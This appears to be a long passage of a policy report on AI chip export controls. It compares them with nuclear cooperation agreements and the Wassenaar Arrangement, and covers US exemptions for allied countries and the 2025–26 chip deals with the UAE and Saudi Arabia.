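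A day after the signing, President Trump made the agreement conditional on Saudi Arabia recognising Israel and wrote that there would be "no enrichment of material". Hindustan Times' *A pact, then a spanner* notes that it was unclear whether this ruled out all enrichment or only enrichment to weapons grade. The agreement then went to Congress. The NUS Middle East Institute's *US-Saudi Nuclear Deal* forecast that it would take effect in December 2026 unless Congress intervened.

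The researcher Nour Eid told DW that the Emirati agreement lets the UAE renegotiate if a neighbour gets a better deal. The Congressional Research Service describes a narrower right, under which the United States need only consult the UAE, on request, about amending the agreement. A partner that accepts strict chip controls early might want a stronger clause, such as one that automatically raises its allowance if a neighbour gets the same chips for weaker promises. Such a clause would also give Washington a reason to insist on strict terms with the neighbour.

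### India's exception

India could not meet the standard conditions. It had nuclear weapons, had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), and would not open its military facilities to inspectors. It also could not count as a recognised nuclear power, because it first tested a device after the treaty's cut-off date of 1 January 1967. In December 2006 the US Congress passed a law exempting India from some of the requirements, and a 40-year agreement took effect in December 2008.

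In return, India agreed to separate its civilian and military nuclear facilities and place the civilian ones under IAEA safeguards. It also promised to continue its voluntary moratorium on nuclear tests, to align its export controls with international guidelines on nuclear and missile technology, and not to sell enrichment or reprocessing technology to countries that lacked it. India's promise on exports is the closest nuclear precedent for the chip bargain, because a government aligned its export controls in exchange for access to a restricted technology.

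The promise has lasted. India joined the Missile Technology Control Regime in 2016, the Wassenaar Arrangement in 2017 and the Australia Group, which covers chemical and biological goods, in 2018. But the promise was fairly easy to keep. India had already passed a law against exports for weapons of mass destruction in June 2005, a month before the two governments announced their bargain, and it had little wish to help other countries build nuclear weapons. Malaysia would find it harder to keep a promise to restrict chip rentals by Chinese customers, because it would be turning away paying business.

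India obtained a further concession on reprocessing. Kerr and Nikitin explain that it may reprocess American-supplied fuel in new national facilities under IAEA safeguards. In 2010, the American and Indian governments agreed on procedures for two such facilities.

| | UAE, 2009 | India, 2008 | Saudi Arabia, signed 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment and reprocessing | Banned throughout the country | Reprocessing of American-supplied fuel allowed in dedicated facilities | Possible path to enrichment after a study |
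| IAEA safeguards | All nuclear material, plus the Additional Protocol | Civilian facilities only | All nuclear material, with extra inspections only at sites of cooperation with the United States |
| Approval in Congress | Standard procedure | Special laws | Under review in autumn 2026 |

Critics of the Indian exception argued that imported fuel would free India's own scarce uranium for weapons, and that other countries would ask for the same treatment. Pakistan did ask, without success. China then built more reactors there and argued that an earlier contract covered them. China had its own reasons to help Pakistan, and may have used the Indian exception mainly as an excuse.

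The United States kept its conditions for the UAE, which had no enrichment programme to lose. It dropped one condition for India, which would otherwise have had to open its weapons programme to inspectors, and which it also wanted as a counterweight to China. The United States may face similar pressure over chips, because a partner with a large market or strategic importance can ask for an exception that Malaysia could not get. Each exception makes the next refusal harder to defend, but the Indian case suggests that an exception can still secure lasting export controls if both sides agree on promises the partner can accept.

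### Why suppliers had to agree

In May 1974, India tested its first nuclear device. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes and that used American heavy water. After the test, the main exporters, including the Soviet Union, began meeting in London to agree on common conditions, and they became the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

Nuclear suppliers needed common conditions because they were competing for customers. In 1975 West Germany agreed to supply Brazil with enrichment and reprocessing technology, and France was negotiating to sell reprocessing plants to Pakistan and South Korea. A country that found American terms too strict could try another supplier. The Nuclear Suppliers Group published its first guidelines in 1978, but they did not require a buyer to accept safeguards on all its nuclear material.

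Congress imposed that requirement in 1978, but the United States was acting alone, and another supplier replaced it at India's Tarapur power station. American companies had built the station's two reactors, which ran on American fuel. When the new law made further supply impossible, France took over under a 1982 arrangement. The United States lost the fuel business and much of its leverage, while India kept its unsafeguarded facilities.

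In 1992 the group adopted full safeguards as a condition of supply. France then stopped fuelling Tarapur, but China, which did not join the group until 2004, supplied fuel instead. The common rule had stopped more sellers than the American one, but it could not bind a seller outside the group.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group decides by consensus, so the United States needed all 45 members to agree before any of them could sell to India under the 2008 bargain. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand were among those that resisted, and the waiver passed that September only after India restated its commitments. The United States had done most of the diplomatic work, but its competitors benefited sooner. France signed its own nuclear agreement with India within weeks, before the United States did. American companies had still not built a reactor under the deal by 2025, partly because a 2010 Indian law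 exposed suppliers to claims after an accident.

A chip agreement carries less of that risk while Huawei has few chips to export. If Huawei's output grows, a Malaysian government that dislikes American conditions will be in a position more like India's when France offered fuel for Tarapur.

### The Wassenaar Arrangement

The Wassenaar Arrangement, which succeeded CoCom in 1996, is the obvious existing body for controls on AI chips. Its 42 member states agree on lists of arms and dual-use goods, including many electronics and computers, and control those goods under their own laws. Any member can block a change to the lists.

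However, members of the Wassenaar Arrangement cannot veto one another's sales. Each government decides on its own licences, whereas under CoCom one government could stop another from making an exception to the embargo. If Japan refuses to sell a particularly sensitive item to a buyer and Italy later approves essentially the same sale, Italy should inform the other members, normally within 60 days, but the sale can go ahead. A member can therefore comply fully and still supply a buyer that the United States wants to exclude.

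Russia is the greatest obstacle to using the arrangement for AI chips, since it is itself a target of the American controls and has already blocked other proposals there. The founding document also states that the arrangement is not directed against any state or group of states, which fits poorly with a policy aimed mainly at China.

Even with Russia's consent, the arrangement would not cover several of the places that matter most. Taiwan, where TSMC makes Nvidia's chips, is not a member, and neither are Singapore, Malaysia, the UAE and China. Members normally revise the lists once a year, after months of technical meetings, so a threshold might be out of date by the time governments add it to their national laws. Each government also makes its own licensing decisions, so the lists could not set a chip allowance for any country.

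A Wassenaar listing would still have been useful. Singapore and the European Union both base their export control lists on multilateral agreements, so one decision could have changed the law in dozens of countries. Without a listing, the United States has to persuade each government separately.

Consensus is harder to reach in larger groups, which helps explain why governments turned to smaller ones. If each member independently had a 2 percent chance of objecting to a proposal, a group of 42 would agree with a probability of 0.98⁴² ≈ 43 percent, and a group of four with a probability of 0.98⁴ ≈ 92 percent. Real objections are not independent, and Russia would almost certainly object, but a large group would find consensus harder even without Russia. In 2023 the United States needed only Japan and the Netherlands to restrict much of the most advanced chipmaking equipment, because few companies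 elsewhere could supply substitutes. Small groups are less effective against diversion, since smugglers can reroute goods through any country left out.

### Proposals for a nuclear bargain in chips

Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) is the most detailed attempt to apply the nuclear bargain to chips. It proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" among the countries that make advanced AI chips and the equipment to produce them. Members would not export large quantities of the best chips to any country that failed to meet the safeguards of a new International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA. A country that accepted the safeguards and tracked its chips could buy as many as it needed for large data centres, and one that later came into compliance could regain access.

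Belfield expects the agreement to develop in four phases:

1. Members give each advanced chip a unique identity and record its owners in a registry.
2. Companies keep a chain of custody, so that the last recorded holder is responsible if a chip disappears, and auditors check the records at random.
3. Manufacturers build in security features, which could include location verification.
4. Members withhold the chips from countries that stay outside the safeguards.

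The safeguards are mainly meant to ensure that no company trains a very powerful model without its government's knowledge and independent safety tests. Belfield's bargain would therefore require a partner country to regulate its AI developers as well as its chip traders. This would demand far more of a country like the UAE, which has ambitious developers, than of one whose data centres mostly serve foreign customers.

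Belfield suggests that the registry could start with reports from just six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. These reports would show where most chips went first, but would reveal much less about resale, which was the main problem in the Megaspeed and Supermicro cases. Most of the registry's effect on smuggling would therefore come from the second phase. Belfield wrote that diversion was small and insignificant by most assessments, but Epoch AI's smuggling estimate has since made that judgement out of date.

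*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a worldwide system that could halt any training run above a set amount of computing power, through export controls, limits on chip production and caps built into the hardware. It cites the NPT and the Wassenaar Arrangement as precedents, but Wassenaar is a poor precedent for such a system because it has no inspectors and cannot block an export that a member has licensed.

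Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, is more sceptical of restriction. He argues that limits on access push demand towards smugglers and unsupervised providers unless governments also offer a monitored alternative. He proposes an institution similar to the IAEA, combined with chips that can prove what they are running. He writes mainly about freely downloadable models, but his argument also supports one part of Belfield's design. Countries have more reason to stay within the system, and less reason to evade it, if they can qualify for chips than if they are permanently excluded.

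### How far chips resemble nuclear material

Inspectors can count both chips and nuclear material, but they can tolerate larger errors with chips. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb, so even a small loss is serious. If inspectors overlooked 1 percent of a 50,000-chip allowance, they would miss 500 chips, or about 2 percent of the number used to train GPT-4.

It is harder to verify how AI chips are used than how nuclear material is used. Power reactors normally run on uranium that is too weakly enriched for a bomb, and a country needs recognisable facilities to make weapons material. The same AI chips can switch from running a hospital's chatbot to training a military model within a day. Nuclear inspectors' basic method is to check that the material is still where it should be. Checking chips this way would not detect a switch to military use or remote access by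 a forbidden customer.

Chip agreements have an advantage over nuclear ones because chips have fewer suppliers. Belfield reports that each of the dual-use goods covered by the Nuclear Suppliers Group has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making advanced chips depend on one to three companies. The UAE bought its four reactors from South Korea's Kepco, and Saudi Arabia could credibly point to China and Russia as alternative suppliers, but large buyers of AI chips don't yet have comparable alternatives.

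Chips also go out of date much faster than reactors, which can run for 60 years. Belfield argues that this makes chips hard to stockpile, so a supplier can pressure a partner by withholding the next generation. If the largest training runs keep growing at their recent rate, a stock of chips just big enough for one today would provide less than 6 percent of the computing power needed for one in two years. But the old chips would still work. According to figures Gomes cites, the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold in under two years, partly because of better software that older chips can also use. The threat to stop supply is therefore powerful against a country that wants to train leading models, but less so against one that mainly wants to run them.

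Civilian demand for AI chips makes the bargain more attractive but harder to police. About 30 countries operate just over 400 power reactors, and governments closely supervise all of them. By contrast, Malaysia's 117 approved data centre projects belong mostly to private companies with commercial reasons to keep their customers secret. Belfield would exempt small quantities and ordinary chips, and estimates that the most advanced AI chips make up about one in 400,000 of all chips. These exemptions would spare most buyers, but a smuggler could still split a large order among many small companies, as with the 2025 framework's small-order exception.

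The nuclear bargain has always been unequal. The U.S. Code requires safeguards on all peaceful nuclear material only in countries without nuclear weapons, while the recognised nuclear powers keep their arsenals and promise in the NPT to work towards disarmament. Belfield acknowledges that critics could attack a chip agreement, like the NPT, for dividing the world into countries that are allowed a dangerous capability and countries that are not. The United States already has about three-quarters of the world's computing power in large AI clusters, according to a 2025 estimate cited by Gomes.

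Belfield answers that members would apply the same safeguards at home. When he wrote, a presidential order required American developers to report their largest training runs, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The United States would probably have to adopt new rules for its own companies before it could credibly demand them abroad. A narrower agreement on export controls would avoid this problem, because the United States already restricts its own companies' chip exports. The United States could still accept some of the same duties, such as reporting the chips in American data centres to a shared registry, without limiting its own stock of chips.

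## Exemptions since 2022 for countries that adopt matching controls

Since 2022 the United States has rewarded several groups of partners for matching its export controls by exempting them from some of its own rules. These exemptions cover exports to Russia, chipmaking equipment, and quantum computers and other emerging technologies. The United States gives up less by granting an exemption than by raising a chip allowance, because an exemption doesn't put more chips within smugglers' reach. It mostly replaces an American licence with one from the partner's own government, so the United States is worse off only if the partner approves sales that American officials would have stopped.

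### Russia: exemption for a promise

When Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to a wide range of goods bound for Russia, and within a week to goods bound for Belarus. A foreign company that made electronics with American software now needed an American licence to sell them to a Russian buyer, unless its country was on a list of excluded countries. To get on the list, a country had to commit to "substantially similar" controls under its own law, according to BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions Excluded Countries* (2022). BIS also ignored some of the less sensitive American parts in these countries' products when it calculated whether a product contained enough American content to fall under US rules.

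The first list had 32 countries: the 27 members of the EU, Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan and New Zealand. South Korea joined in March 2022, followed by Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland in April and Taiwan in February 2023. BIS's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 746* (2024) lists the resulting 38 countries.

South Korea is the most informative case because BIS left it off the first list. It had imposed no sanctions after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Seoul Searching* (2023). Just after the 2022 invasion, the government still ruled out independent sanctions, according to Asia Economy's *'Ukraine Invasion' Government Response Measures and Diplomacy Put to the Test*. But on 28 February it decided to block exports of strategic items to Russia and left its ministries to settle what to do about other goods, as South Korea's Ministry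 of Foreign Affairs announced.

On 3 March South Korea's trade ministry reported that the United States would grant an exemption only if South Korea independently adopted controls similar to its own (Lee 2022, *Ministry of Trade, Industry and Energy Reveals Position on Export Controls*). The two governments reached an agreement within about a day. The exemption took effect on 4 March, eight days after the American rule.

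BIS exempted South Korea before the country had put all its promised controls in place. The *Addition to the List of Countries Excluded From Certain License Requirements* (2022) cites South Korea's "commitment to implement" similar controls, and Lee's *US Includes Korea in FDPR Exemption Countries* (2022) reports that Seoul was still planning to raise its controls to the American level. In early 2023, South Korea's permit list for Russia and Belarus covered 57 types of goods outside the strategic list, mostly electrical and electronic products. That year the government expanded the permit list to 798 types, adding machinery, chemicals, vehicles and quantum computers.

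The exemption was probably worth less to South Korean companies than their early fears suggested, because the Commerce Department had told Seoul that it could make exceptions to the rule for smartphones, cars and washing machines meant for ordinary consumers, and that it would consider sales to South Korean subsidiaries in Russia case by case. With the exemption, companies still needed permits, but they could apply to their own government in their own language. That may be a considerable benefit for a government worried about sovereignty, and the United States did not have to give up any goods to provide it.

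South Korea's exports to Russia fell by 36.5 percent in 2022, from $9.98 billion to $6.33 billion. Export controls can explain only part of this. The government did not expand its permit list until 2023. By then it had cut off major Russian banks, and many companies had closed or scaled down their Russian factories. Cars and home appliances also made up much of the trade before the war.

Goods could still reach Russia through countries outside the coalition. China, Turkey, and the countries of Central Asia and the Gulf are not among the 38. In 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave itself the power to treat companies in third countries as Russian military buyers, partly, it said at the time, to discourage them from "backfilling" what Russia could no longer get elsewhere. In August 2024 it extended the foreign direct product rule to more blacklisted companies that it considered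 likely to be involved in supplying Russia (*Implementation of Additional Sanctions Against Russia and Belarus* (2024)). South Korea's trade ministry also promised in 2023 to step up enforcement against goods that reached Russia through third countries. These measures do not show how much trade took indirect routes, but BIS would have had little reason to add another measure two and a half years into the war if the amount had been negligible.

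### Chipmaking equipment: the United States goes first

In October 2022 the United States restricted the sale of advanced chipmaking equipment to China before any other supplier country had agreed to do the same. Restricting American companies alone could not cut off China's supply. In 2024 the United States accounted for 41 percent of the value added in chipmaking equipment, and Europe and Japan for 24 percent each, according to figures reproduced by the American Action Forum, a Washington think tank. Those shares understate the importance of the Netherlands, because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines used to print the most advanced chips.

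Allen and Goldston quote a US official who told Reuters that unilateral controls would "lose effectiveness over time if other countries don't join us". The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) received 43 public comments on the October 2022 rules. Many commenters objected that it should have secured other governments' support first, and that foreign companies would now avoid American parts. BIS (2023) replied a year later that the threat to national security was too urgent to wait for the Wassenaar Arrangement.

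Japan and the Netherlands adopted their own controls in 2023, after a reported agreement with the United States. Japan put licence requirements on 23 types of equipment. In June the Netherlands required licences for equipment it had not previously controlled, using a clause in the EU's export regulation that lets a member state act alone for reasons of public security.

Both governments were under pressure from two sides. China's ambassador to the Netherlands, Tan Jian, warned that his country "won't just swallow this". The United States could claim jurisdiction over their companies' products, and it broadened that claim in October 2023. BIS normally disregards a foreign-made product if American components make up only a small share of its value, but it reduced the permitted share to zero for one class of lithography equipment.

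The same October 2023 rule gave allied companies some relief. A year earlier, BIS had required Americans to get a licence for any work supporting advanced chip production in China, even if they used no American equipment. The new rule relaxed this requirement for Americans working for companies based in closely allied countries. It also gave toolmakers in those countries extra time to find suppliers outside the restricted countries. Since the relief applied to close allies in general, it was at most a loose reward for what Japan and the Netherlands had done.

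Their controls still left gaps. Neither country's rules singled out China, so officials could in principle approve any sale there. Allen and Goldston found in March 2025 that most allies also had no equivalent of the US restriction on Americans' services. Chipmaking machines need regular maintenance, so a control on machines alone can stop a Chinese plant from buying new ones but leaves foreign engineers free to keep the old ones running.

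In December 2024 BIS used the foreign direct product rule to control much of what the allies had not controlled. One new rule applied to advanced equipment bound for any restricted country, and another to a wider range of equipment, including less advanced tools, bound for certain blacklisted companies, mainly in China. Both could apply to a foreign machine because of the chips inside it. BIS told exporters to presume that the rule on blacklisted companies covered any such machine with at least one chip, because almost every chip factory uses some American tools (*Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024)).

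BIS then exempted most exports from the 33 countries listed in *Supplement No. 4 to Part 742* (2024), including Japan, the Netherlands, Germany and Britain. BIS explained that these governments belonged to multilateral export control regimes and had the authority to control the most important equipment. A government could qualify without having used that authority. Bulgaria and Latvia qualified on the same terms as Japan, although they are far less important to the industry.

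Five countries were on the Russia list but not on this one, all of them small or sensitive cases: Cyprus, Malta, Liechtenstein, South Korea and Taiwan. South Korea and Taiwan matter most because both have large chip industries. A country outside the list could still gain an exemption from the rule on advanced equipment by adopting equivalent controls. South Korea faced only a narrow licence requirement for equipment bound for the blacklisted companies, and this would also end if it controlled the items itself. BIS therefore offered South Korea a clear reward for adopting matching controls, but few South Korean companies may have needed it.

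By granting the exemption, the United States gave up some control over foreign companies' sales. A Japanese toolmaker could still sell a blacklisted Chinese plant a less advanced machine that an American competitor could not, unless Japan controlled the machine or stopped the sale for another reason. BIS may have accepted this to avoid a dispute like the one over the Soviet gas pipeline in 1982. The exemption also gave Japan and the Netherlands less reason to close the remaining gaps in their controls, since they were already exempt.

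The published list had not changed by December 2025, according to CustomsMobile's copy of the regulation. CSIS reports that improvements will be hard to negotiate because some of the officials who worked out earlier equipment deals have left BIS.

The MATCH Act, a bill in Congress, would set allies a deadline instead of offering a reward. They would have 150 days to adopt matching controls on chipmaking equipment or face similar restrictions themselves, according to the Vandenberg Coalition's *MATCH Act Primer* (2026). The primer, which supports the bill, argues that current controls do not stop allies from buying American technology and reselling it to China. This overstates the problem, because reselling a controlled American tool abroad requires a US licence. The better argument for the bill concerns the equipment that allied companies make, and its servicing.

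A deadline of 150 days would be very short for a government that needs a new law. In the 1980s South Korea took two years just to get its export control agreement with the United States through parliament. Japan and the Netherlands could add items to their export control lists faster, but neither could easily create an American-style blacklist or a control on engineers' services in five months.

### Quantum computers and other new technologies: exemption item by item

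In September 2024, between these two rounds of equipment controls, BIS tried a more exact method of exemption. It imposed worldwide licence requirements on quantum computers and their components, some equipment for 3D printing and chipmaking, and related technology, none of which Wassenaar had agreed to control. BIS's *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024) also created a licence exception called Implemented Export Controls, which lets exporters ship an item without an individual licence to a country whose government has put an equivalent control on that item.

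Each government qualifies one item at a time by putting a matching control into force, and BIS publishes the results. A promise or a general power to impose controls is not enough. By December 2024, 14 partners had qualified for quantum computers. Only five of them (Britain, Finland, Italy, the Netherlands and Norway) had qualified for the 3D printing equipment, and the same five had qualified for every item in BIS's *License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC) Eligible Items and Destinations* (2024). Canadian officials could see from the table exactly which controls Canada would have to add. Malaysian officials had no comparable list when BIS offered to double their country's chip cap in January 2025.

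Eight partners qualified for at least one item on the first day, 6 September: Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and Spain. Denmark and Finland followed on 17 September, when BIS also expanded Japan's entries to match the controls Japan had put into force (*Updated License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC) Eligible Items and Destinations* (2024)). Norway qualified on 1 November, and the Netherlands, New Zealand and Slovenia on 2 December.

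BIS had given exporters of quantum items to many friendly countries until 5 November to comply, so Norway qualified four days before sales to its buyers would have started to need licences. Governments usually need months to draft and approve a control, and BIS described the whole set of controls as the product of extensive discussions with its partners. Most of the countries that qualified late had therefore probably begun work before September, rather than in response to the deadline.

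In Europe, alignment has since spread by another route. Several EU members, including France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain, adopted national lists that differed in wording and coverage. In 2025 the European Commission updated the EU's common list with items that member states supported but Russia had blocked at Wassenaar, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. The update took effect on 15 November 2025 and covers quantum systems, semiconductors and high-performance electronics, according to Cooley's *EU Issues 2025 Update to Dual-Use Control List* (2025). It extended these controls to members that had never adopted their own. Hogan Lovells attributes the update to Russia's vetoes and the confusion caused by separate national lists, and does not mention an American reward.

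### Cause or reward

The dates make it unlikely that the exemptions alone persuaded many governments to adopt controls.

| | Russia, 2022 | Emerging technologies, September 2024 | Chipmaking equipment, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What an exempt country avoids | American licences for many of its own products sold to Russia and Belarus | Individual American licences for items it imports or re-exports | American licences for most of its own equipment sold to China |
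| What it must show | A commitment to similar controls | Equivalent controls in force on each item | For listed countries, membership of export control regimes and the legal power to act |
| Exempt countries | 38 | 14 by December 2024 | 33 |
| Who acted before the exemption | 32 governments had committed by the first list | Eight had qualified for some items on the first day | Japan and the Netherlands, in 2023 |
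| Evidence that it changed policy | Good for South Korea, weak elsewhere | Weak | Weak |

A government that adopted controls before BIS published an exemption may still have done so because of the exemption. American negotiators could have described it in private months earlier, giving that government a reason to draft its controls in time. Eight partners qualified on the first day in September 2024, which is consistent with this explanation. It is equally consistent with a simpler one, in which governments with similar fears about quantum computing agreed on a list and BIS then exempted the countries that had adopted it.

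South Korea's response in 2022 is the best evidence that an exemption can change policy. The government said it would not act independently, learned what the exemption required, and within days promised to match the American controls. The Korea Times' *Korea wins exemption from US' expanded export restrictions on Russia* (2022) describes how the American rule threatened major exporters that used American technology. But Russia had also invaded Ukraine, and Seoul had decided to block strategic exports before it knew the exemption's terms. The exemption therefore probably had more influence on how far and how fast South Korea went, especially on goods outside its strategic list, than on whether it acted.

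South Korea's case also shows why threats and rewards are hard to separate here. The exemption was valuable only because BIS had just imposed the rule on everyone. Agreeing was politically easy for Seoul because the United States presented its demand as an invitation to join a coalition of respected allies. Malaysia would have less reason to see an exemption as such an invitation if the coalition's main target were its largest customer.

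An exemption can be useful even if it only rewards a government for a control it has already agreed to. If companies that lose sales later complain, the government can point to the exemption as a benefit. The government also has a reason to keep the control, since BIS could withdraw the exemption if the control lapsed. The record since 2022 is too short to tell whether exemptions have these effects.

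These exemptions did not guarantee easier access to AI chips. Of the 14 partners that had qualified for the quantum computer exemption by December 2024, 13 were in the favoured group when BIS set its chip caps the following month. The exception, Slovenia, got a cap on AI chips even though it had matched the American control on quantum computers.

### Suppliers and buyers

Most of the countries that earned these exemptions were suppliers, meaning their companies made the controlled goods or close substitutes. In explaining its September 2024 policy, BIS argued that controls work best when "supplier countries" adopt them together.

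When another supplier country adopts matching controls, China can no longer turn to that country's companies to replace banned American machines. Suppose China buys 50 machines of a certain type each year from American companies and 50 from Japanese ones. If the United States bans its companies' sales and the Japanese companies can build 40 more, China loses only 10 machines, although American companies lose 50 sales. If Japan then adopts the same ban, China loses the other 90. This hypothetical example shows why Washington was so eager for Japan and the Netherlands to cooperate, and why American toolmakers had a commercial interest in their cooperation.

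Malaysia has no comparable product to withhold, so its cooperation closes a transit route. There are many more possible transit countries than makers of advanced lithography machines. American chip designers also gain less commercially from enforcement in Malaysia than toolmakers gained from enforcement in Japan, because Nvidia has already sold the chips that are smuggled.

The difference also limits how Washington can reward cooperation. It can let Japanese officials license Japanese machines, because Japan's own controls then replace the American ones. But exempting Malaysian traders from American re-export licences would remove one of the main legal barriers to sending Nvidia chips to China. Malaysia would first have to show that its permits worked at least as well, which would be hard without a record of who imports the chips. Washington therefore has to offer a country like Malaysia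 more chips, or easier licences to import them.

Checking on a supplier is also easier. A handful of companies make most advanced chipmaking tools, and BIS noted in 2023 that these companies typically have staff on site to help customers operate the tools. An engineer who visits a Chinese plant every month will probably notice if a machine disappears. AI chips are smaller, pass through many more hands and don't require visits from the manufacturer.

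Some partners are both suppliers and buyers. Taiwan makes Nvidia's chips and assembles many of the servers that contain them. South Korea produces memory chips that AI systems need, and the MIT Center for International Studies lists it with Japan and the Netherlands among the allies whose help Washington needs to slow China's progress significantly. Taiwan and South Korea also import large numbers of finished AI chips. An agreement could give either one an exemption for controlling exports of its own products and a larger allowance for controlling the American chips it imports.

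The United Arab Emirates, which is closer to a pure buyer, received an exemption in July 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) moved it to a more favoured group of countries in recognition of its "commitment to implementing effective export controls". The Emirati government and approved companies became eligible to receive many sensitive goods without individual licences. BIS rewarded a commitment, as it had with South Korea in 2022, but it kept the licence requirement for AI chips, with some exceptions, so the UAE still had to negotiate for the goods it wanted most.

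## The bilateral chip deals of 2025 and 2026

After BIS abandoned the chip caps in May 2025, the United States negotiated over chips one country at a time. It approved large sales to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia but published few of the terms. Malaysia signed a trade agreement that offered it lower tariffs but no chips, and in it made a much broader promise to align its export controls than either Gulf state is known to have made.

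### Microsoft and G42

The Gulf deals grew out of an arrangement with G42, an Emirati AI group whose chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed al-Nahyan, is also the country's national security adviser. In 2023, G42 reached an understanding with BIS that it would cut back its presence in China or face possible penalties, according to people cited in Bloomberg Law's *G42 Made Secret Pact to Divest From China Before Microsoft Deal* (2024). Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42 in April 2024. Washington liked the deal because it pushed Huawei out, Lim (2024) reports in *The White House explains why it liked Microsoft’s investment*.

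G42 and Microsoft also signed an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. Despite its name, neither government was a party, though the companies called it binding and said both governments had been closely consulted. It sets standards for cybersecurity, export controls, data protection and responsible AI, according to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*. G42 therefore took on duties that the UAE did not, and the agreement did not make the UAE more likely to prosecute a trader in Dubai who resold chips to China.

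G42's break with China may also have been less complete than it looked. Axios' *Advanced AI chips cleared for export to UAE under Microsoft deal* (2024) cites a Bloomberg report that a fund overseen by Sheikh Tahnoon took over the Chinese investments G42 gave up. Sheikh Tahnoon chairs G42, and his private investment firm is its parent company. If the report is right, G42 kept its promise to divest while its chairman still oversaw the investments, which is why such promises need to specify who may buy.

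Washington cleared chips for the partnership in December 2024, after delays over the risk that the technology would reach China. The Biden administration had spent months helping to broker the deal but, according to Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, failed to reach a broader agreement with the Emirati government. The two presidents did sign an AI cooperation agreement in September 2024, according to CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*, but the agreement evidently did not settle the licences, since Microsoft was still waiting for them.

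The quantities were modest. Microsoft says its early licences let it build up the equivalent of 21,500 A100s in the UAE. An A100 has a TPP of about 5,000, so this would be roughly 6,800 H100-equivalents if Microsoft converted by TPP.

### Promised, licensed and delivered

The numbers became much larger in May 2025, when President Trump visited the Gulf and announced an AI partnership with the UAE. The New Arab's *US approves Nvidia AI chip exports to UAE* cites a Reuters report of a preliminary agreement that would let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, at least through 2027. A fifth were meant for G42, according to The Star's *US clears Nvidia sales to UAE amid AI diplomacy* (2025). These figures come from the press. A later BIS rule cites the May 2025 framework but gives neither its terms nor any quantity.

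If each chip had the TPP of a B200, 500,000 chips a year would equal about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. That annual total is 11 times what a fully doubled cap would have allowed over three years, although companies with their own approvals could have imported more outside the cap.

Licences came more slowly. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department announced in its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* that G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, could each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, a newer Nvidia product. If each GB300 is counted at the B200's TPP, which is if anything too low, each approval came to about 80,000 H100-equivalents. G42's first licence alone was well above the original cap for the whole UAE, but it covered only about a third of the 100,000 chips a year that G42 had reportedly been promised.

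| | United Arab Emirates | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| Planned | 500,000 chips a year from 2025 (press report, May 2025) | 600,000 chips that Humain said it would buy (November 2025) |
| Licensed | GB300s equal to 60,400 A100s for Microsoft (September 2025); up to 35,000 GB300s for G42 (November 2025) | Up to 35,000 GB300s for Humain (November 2025) |
| Delivered | A "first batch" of undisclosed size (announced 8 May 2026) | No delivery date in the Commerce Department's statement |
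| Licence requirement lifted | For the government and ten named companies (July 2026) | No |

The National's *UAE receives first shipment of Nvidia's advanced AI chips* (2026) reports that the Emirati ambassador, Yousef Al Otaiba, announced the delivery while in Washington. Microsoft already had thousands of advanced Nvidia chips in the UAE, but this shipment was probably the first for G42, because Khaleej Times' *UAE a ‘great American ally’, says US official* (2026) connects it to the November approval. If so, G42 waited a year after the May 2025 framework to receive it, even with the support of both governments.

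The Gulf states want far more chips than the US has approved. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) calls 35,000 chips modest beside the roughly 500,000 that a one-gigawatt data centre needs. By that ratio, the first 200 megawatts of G42's campus in Abu Dhabi would hold 100,000 chips, nearly three times the number allowed by its first licence, and the full five gigawatts would hold 2.5 million. The institute considers the approvals important mainly because they created a legal route for larger sales.

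Saudi Arabia is further behind. Humain's approval covered about 6 percent of the chips it planned to buy. *AI plans 'have not changed' in Middle East despite Iran conflict* (Combs, 2026) reports that Nvidia executive Ruth Berry said in October 2026 that the company remained committed to the region despite the conflict, but her statement does not establish that chips have been delivered.

### What the Gulf states promised in return

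The Commerce Department made both approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" and said that BIS would monitor compliance. Its statement does not list the requirements or mention Chinese suppliers or re-export. General US rules, which already applied to every buyer, still bar G42 and Humain from sending the chips to China without a licence.

The best-documented commitment is the Common Operating Picture, a monitoring system that G42 is testing. According to the UAE Embassy, it uses cryptography to track every workload on a cluster and shows US partners in real time who is using the chips. If it works as described, it could expose forbidden remote users, which inspections and location checks cannot do. But the embassy has an interest in making the system look good. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, has called it voluntary, so G42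 might be free to stop using it. The system covers only G42's own clusters, not the rest of the country's chips.

In July 2026, BIS went further and dropped the licence requirement for some buyers in the United Arab Emirates. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) lists government agencies, G42, its affiliate Core42, and eight American companies, including Microsoft, OpenAI and Amazon. The rule sets no maximum quantity, but every final user of a shipment must be on the list, so G42 still needs a licence to pass chips to an unlisted company in Abu Dhabi. The ordinary bans on military and certain other uses also still apply.

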